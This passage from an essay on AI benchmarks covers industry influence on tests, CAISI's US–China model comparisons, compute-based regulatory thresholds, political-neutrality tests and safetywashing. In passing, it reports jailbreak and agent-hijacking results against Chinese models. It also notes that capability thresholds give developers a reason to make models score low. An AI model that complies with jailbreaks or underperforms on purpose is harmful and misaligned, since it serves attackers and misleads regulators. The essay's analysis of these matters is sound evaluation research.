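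The theory is less convincing when applied to all evaluation, since Arena and Design Arena have found plenty of paying customers. But they mostly sell private analysis, which they can withhold from people who don't pay. The shortage Esposito and Zhang describe should be worst for tests whose results everyone can use and whose makers have nothing else to sell.

Esposito and Zhang's evidence is also limited. It comes from micro1, a company that supplies professionals for AI training and evaluation and would benefit if more people believed that expert evaluators were scarce and worth paying for. Among more than 1,000 of these professionals, the hourly pay premium over their main jobs was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest. This suggests that people who can do hard evaluation work are scarce, but not that society spends too little on it. Esposito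 and Zhang acknowledge that nobody has measured what share of a benchmark's value its makers capture.

They also predict that companies will try harder to influence a test as more money depends on it. A company that can influence which items are included doesn't have to change any weights openly. They recommend keeping the live questions secret but publishing the procedures, including who governs the test, who wrote it and how it is checked for leaks. FrontierMath's developers kept its questions from the public in 2024, but they also didn't disclose who owned them.

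### The case for tests made by industry

Despite these conflicts of interest, tests without any industry involvement would probably be worse. Developers have unreleased models, large computing budgets and a good idea of what people use AI for. Epoch says that OpenAI contributed technical expertise as well as money to FrontierMath, and OpenAI gave Epoch access to GPT-5.4, which let Epoch test the model before its release. Lambert (2026) argues in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that the field knows much better how to raise scores than how to create meaningful tests at the frontier. If so, excluding developers would make those tests even harder to create.

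Companies also have a strong reason to keep their internal tests accurate, because a developer that can't tell whether a new training method works will waste money on methods that don't. Besiroglu similarly wrote that AI laboratories benefit greatly from uncontaminated tests. Companies have less reason, however, to publish results that make a product look bad.

Misleading scores can also damage a company's reputation. In April 2025, after users questioned Llama 4's rank, Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the version it submitted was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena also added the public version to the leaderboard and tightened its rules. Its public criticism of a major developer is evidence against the idea that it will always protect such companies,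 although it did not yet have a paid service with customers to lose.

These penalties work only when outsiders can check a company's scores. Arena could test the version of Llama 4 that Meta released, and Epoch could test o3 once OpenAI put it on sale. Both corrections came after the launch publicity, and the one for o3 came about four months later. If a company announces a score for a model it never releases, outsiders can't test it.

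## Why do political disputes become disputes about metrics?

Governments, like companies, have a stake in AI test scores. They cite scores as evidence that their country is ahead, use them to decide which models to regulate, and sometimes ask for them before buying a model. *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* (Abdu and Jacobs, 2026) describes AI evaluations as a "proxy battleground" for political manoeuvring.

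### How a proxy fight begins

Nobody can directly observe national leadership, political neutrality or safety, so an institution that wants to act on one of these aims picks something it can observe and ties money, legal duties or prestige to the result. Anyone who cares about the aim, or wants the money, then has a reason to fight over the measure. For example, once a government bases benefits on a poverty line, moving the line changes how many people get help, so people who disagree about what the state owes the poor can end up arguing about the price of groceries.

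Technical objections also sound more impartial than political ones. Abdu and Jacobs argue that people exploit this by talking about evaluations as if they were standards. In other fields, experts and interested groups first negotiate a standard, and evaluators then check whether products meet it. In AI, the evaluation usually comes first, without negotiation, and a company that writes a test of election misinformation can pass for an authority on elections. Some test makers are open about their political role. The ARC Prize Foundation, quoted by Abdu and Jacobs, calls benchmarks "both technical tools and diplomatic levers".

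One sign that a dispute is a proxy fight rather than an ordinary technical disagreement is that settling the measurement question wouldn't change the sides' views of the policy. Engineers who disagree about whether a bridge can carry 40-tonne lorries will agree to open it if it passes a load test, but people who disagree about immigration probably won't switch sides when a statistician corrects the number of arrivals.

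People rarely say what would change their minds, so we have to infer from their behavior whether a dispute about a metric stands in for a political one. Signs that it does include dropping a measure once its results no longer support their position, or citing opposite results in support of the same policy. But such a dispute can still contain a factual question with a right answer, and the people in it may be sincere.

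### How far behind is China?

In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests AI systems, compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model solved over 20% more of the software and cybersecurity tasks. When testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt meant to bypass a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

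President Trump's AI Action Plan had required CAISI to carry out such evaluations. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". Hartford, who makes uncensored open models, called the evaluation "a political hit piece disguised as science" in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*. Hartford objected that CAISI used private tests nobody else can reproduce, left out other open models, and looked for Chinese but not American bias.

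The complaint about open models is only partly right. CAISI left out Llama and Mistral but did include OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. Private tests prevent outsiders from checking the results, but public tests may overstate how capable open models are. *How far behind are open models* estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two.

Hartford's point about bias is harder to answer. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) gives the rates as 5% in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2–3% for the American models. The difference may be real, but a test built from the Chinese government's talking points can't show whether American models repeat the US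 government's.

CAISI's later work is more careful. Before testing DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, CAISI (2026) committed to a set of benchmarks so that it couldn't pick them by their results. It estimated ability using a method related to the one behind Epoch's index, on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 Pro has a 50% chance of completing. CAISI concluded that V4 Pro performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. On the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report, V4 Pro looked level with models that were two months old.

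In *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, Brand and Lambert (2026) attribute the large difference to three of the nine benchmarks, those covering cybersecurity, abstract puzzles and translating programs into other programming languages. Simple averages of CAISI's published scores support this explanation.

| Benchmarks | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three that Brand and Lambert name | 76.0% | 40.7% | 35.3 points |
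| The other six | 91.8% | 87.8% | 4.0 points |
| All nine | 86.6% | 72.1% | 14.4 points |

There are reasons to be wary of the top row, because CAISI estimated V4 Pro's cybersecurity score from only some of the tasks and keeps the program-translation test private. But the middle row is poorly suited to showing a gap, because both models score at least 90% on four of its six tests. Brand and Lambert also think CAISI's simple test set-up holds models back, though Brand believes open models are closer to the frontier than Lambert does. This looks like an ordinary technical disagreement that better tests could settle.

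CAISI has also published results that don't fit Lutnick's message well. V4 Pro was cheaper to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), none of the publicly available attacks hijacked that Chinese model when it worked as an agent. For the mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt the developer recommended, and scores were 5–10% lower without it. This suggests that CAISI's staff weren't simply producing results to support his message.

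The gap looks different on other measures. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence measured a 6% performance gap in June, down from 9% in May. By October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3%. These figures can all be correct, because a percentage gap shrinks as tests saturate, even if the time it takes to catch up stays the same.

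Opposing sides can even cite the same experiment. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated corporate network, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. Kimi K3 also completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Someone stressing the American lead can cite the averages, while someone stressing the danger can cite the complete attack.

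The argument about the size of the gap seems to be mostly a proxy for a dispute about policy. Lutnick treated DeepSeek's weakness as a reason not to rely on Chinese AI, while Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, an essay by a former State Department official, argues that the threat from Chinese models will grow with their capabilities. Both weak and strong Chinese models are therefore used to argue for restriction. Hartford similarly defends DeepSeek's openness while granting that its models are less polished.

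The security results are different, because a company choosing a model has reason to care how easily strangers can hijack it, wherever it was made. The Just Security essay proposes common standards under which any model that passes, including a Chinese one, would count as safe. But it also calls for the United States to "degrade China's AI developers", without making this conditional on any test result.

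The censorship measure has itself become a subject of political dispute. In December 2025 CAISI reported that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points in Chinese but 7% in English. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 had no censorship section. In August Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with the party, wrote to Lutnick to ask why CAISI had stopped publishing such results and to complain that it had no permanent director (Khanna 2026). Members of both American parties therefore wanted this measure, and a Democrat criticized a Republican administration for not publishing it.

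China has its own tests. Jamestown Foundation's *AI Leadership Depends on What is Measured* describes a report by the Chinese evaluation organisation SuperCLUE, in which Chinese open models beat Western open models, though foreign models still led in reasoning and agent work. CAICT, a think tank within China's industry ministry, checks models for gender bias, violent content and breaches of "public order and morality". The same answer about Tiananmen Square could raise a model's score in an American evaluation and lower it in a Chinese one. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, Chinese companies can register for CAICT's tests and receive certificates.

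In *The Geopolitics of AI Benchmarks*, Deshmukh (2026) recommends "evaluation sovereignty" for countries that build neither the leading models nor the leading tests, meaning that domestic institutions should be able to design and audit their own tests. Deshmukh's best example is that Western fairness tests detect caste stereotypes poorly.

### Where should the law draw the line?

The EU AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", which it defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. These developers must test their models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Regulators can also designate models below that threshold on other grounds, including benchmark results and the number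 of users.

Supporters of the computing threshold point out that a developer can estimate the computation before training, that an auditor can check it afterwards, and that the developer can't reduce it by making the finished model answer badly. Critics reply that the threshold is based on the computation used to train a model rather than on the model's abilities. Suppose better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by two thirds every year. An ability that took 3 × 10²⁵ operations in the first year would take 10²⁵ in the second and about 3 × 10²⁴ in the third, so a fixed threshold would soon miss models as capable as the ones it used to catch. The Act allows the European Commission to update the threshold for this reason.

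In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, argued for measuring capability directly. Kaplan wrote that better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in capability. Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets its threshold at 10²⁶, so some of the world's most capable models could fall below it. Kaplan still called computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Limits on computation might therefore slow a laboratory even if they are a poor way to sort finished models.

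Capability thresholds also have a weakness. Developers usually want high scores to impress customers, but a threshold gives those that want to avoid regulation a reason to score low. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 in one set-up and 70.3% in another, so a legal threshold of 80% would cover it only if the law required the first set-up. Regulators would have to either specify the set-up or run the tests themselves, and replace each test as it saturated.

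Abdu and Jacobs are suspicious when companies call for better measurement. They quote Senate testimony by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who described the science of testing AI as "in its infancy" and asked for research funding. They read this as a case for delaying regulation. But in the passage they quote, Amodei wants the research so that a testing and auditing regime will be effective, and a supporter of regulation might ask for the same thing. Kaplan's disclosure is also hard to dismiss as lobbying, since regulators can learn from it that a rule may be missing Anthropic's own models.

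The dispute over the 10²⁵ threshold is partly technical. People who chose it because they thought computation tracked risk should accept a better measure if someone finds one, but someone who opposes any special duties for advanced models will object to the replacement too. To tell technical objections from political ones, readers can check whether critics of a threshold propose one they would accept, and whether they still accept it once it covers their own models or those of companies they favour.

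### Measuring political neutrality

In July 2025 President Trump signed an order titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which Abdu and Jacobs list among the events that exposed the politics in AI evaluation. It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow the principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The administration argued that developers had sacrificed accuracy to ideology, citing a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures. Critics replied that the order is itself partisan because it names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of dogma.

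The order made neutrality a condition of government business, and within four months two of the largest developers had published ways to measure it. OpenAI wrote about 500 prompts on 100 topics, worded from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. An AI grader looked for signs of bias, such as the model volunteering its own opinions or covering only one side. OpenAI reported about 30% less bias in its GPT-5 models than in their predecessors. Anthropic used 1,350 pairs of prompts that asked for the same kind of help from opposing political positions, and had a Claude model judge whether the two answers were equally good. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

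These tests measure different things, and neither fully captures the order's two principles. Suppose one user asks for an essay arguing that vaccines cause autism and another asks for one arguing that they don't. Writing two equally persuasive essays would be even-handed, but telling the first user that the evidence is against the claim would be better truth-seeking. Where the facts favour one side of a partisan argument, a model can't fully satisfy both principles, so somebody has to decide which takes priority.

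Part of the dispute could be technical. Most people would agree that a model is at fault if it writes lively essays for one party and dull ones for the other, and a paired test can detect this. But a score of 95% on such a test wouldn't reconcile people who regard diversity programmes as dogma with people who regard them as basic fairness. Both groups could accept the score and still object to how the model describes the programmes. A company can use the score to show that it tried to comply, which may be enough to keep a contract.

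### Safety scores that follow capability

Many institutions also want to reward safety. In *Safetywashing*, Richard Ren and colleagues (2024) asked whether progress on safety benchmarks is distinct from general progress in AI. They collected the scores of dozens of language models on standard capability tests and extracted a general factor that explained about three quarters of the variation. Then they calculated how closely each safety benchmark correlated with that factor across the models.

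Scores on many safety tests correlated strongly with models' general capability. For TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, the correlation was about 0.8. The choice of metric could matter as much as the topic. For example, a model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, also rewards correct answers, and its correlation with capability was above 0.9. A measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of only about 0.2. On a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models scored worse on safety because they knew more.

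Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting ordinary capability gains as progress on safety. If a company's new model scores higher on TruthfulQA only because it knows more, the company can advertise safety work it never did. They recommend that benchmark makers report how closely scores on their benchmarks correlate with capability, and that safety researchers concentrate on problems that greater capability alone won't solve.

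One reply is that a safety gain still counts if it comes from greater capability. A medical chatbot that gives fewer dangerous answers because it knows more medicine is safer to use. The two scores could also rise together for separate reasons, if newer models are more capable and have had more safety training. Even a correlation of 0.8 leaves 36% of the variation in the safety score unexplained, which could include important differences between equally capable models.

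A low correlation between safety and capability scores doesn't guarantee that a safety test is good, because a noisy test correlates weakly with everything. If the true correlation is 0.8 but only a quarter of the variation in safety scores is real, the observed correlation will be 0.8 × √0.25, or 0.4. A benchmark maker could therefore lower the correlation, and seem to follow the advice of Ren and colleagues, by writing a noisier test. To rule this out, benchmark makers would need to report the test's reliability alongside the correlation.

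If a foundation funds safety research to achieve things that wouldn't happen otherwise, these results give it good reason to move its money away from tests whose scores will rise with capability alone. But people can accept the correlations and still disagree about whether "safety" should mean any reduction in harm or only the reductions that ordinary progress won't bring. People who expect more capable AI to be safer will tend to accept the first meaning, and people who want to slow development have more reason to insist on the second.

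### Moving the standard after the result

Both sceptics and enthusiasts tend to change what they take a test to mean once they know the result. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that programs able to beat anyone at chess would have general intelligence. When chess computers reached the top level in the 1990s without general intelligence, he concluded that chess required less thought than it had seemed to. Enthusiasts reinterpret tests in the models' favour. Microsoft called its above-human score on SuperGLUE a milestone toward general AI. The field soon moved on to harder tests, but few people went back to ask what was wrong with the original claim. When a model fails, enthusiasts may blame the set-up, as OpenAI did with ARC-AGI-3, and they are sometimes right.

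Some simple arithmetic shows when such a change is reasonable. Suppose a sceptic thinks there is a 20% chance that a model can reason. The sceptic expects it to pass a certain test 90% of the time if it can reason and 30% of the time if it can't. A pass should then raise the sceptic's estimate to

(0.2 × 0.9)/(0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3), or about 43%.

A failure should lower it to about 3%. A sceptic who would have counted the failure but ignores the pass is inconsistent, and so is an enthusiast who does the opposite.

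Suppose that researchers examine how the model passed and find a shortcut that would let it succeed 80% of the time without reasoning. With 0.8 in place of 0.3, the estimate after a pass is only about 22%, so the sceptic can fairly reverse nearly all of the increase. The discovery of the shortcut justifies this, which the mere fact that a machine passed could not do. Similarly, the correct answers of the horse Clever Hans stopped being evidence of arithmetic once Pfungst found the signals the horse was following.

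A good reason for revising a standard also applies no matter who benefits. Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath after models had taken it, which more than doubled GPT-5.5's score on the hardest level. This was fair because the problems contained errors that anyone could recognise, and the corrections applied to every company's models. Correcting only the questions that one company's model had failed would have been unfair. Similarly, a sceptic who rejects a model's exam result because the model relied on memory should be ready to reject a student's result for the same reason.

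Replacing a saturated test with a harder one is also reasonable, provided that people still acknowledge the old result. Hofstadter was right to say that he had learned something about chess from chess computers. But someone who keeps finding that each task "didn't require intelligence after all" should eventually name one that does, and someone who keeps announcing milestones should name a result that would count against their claims. Both are much more convincing if they do this before anyone runs the test.
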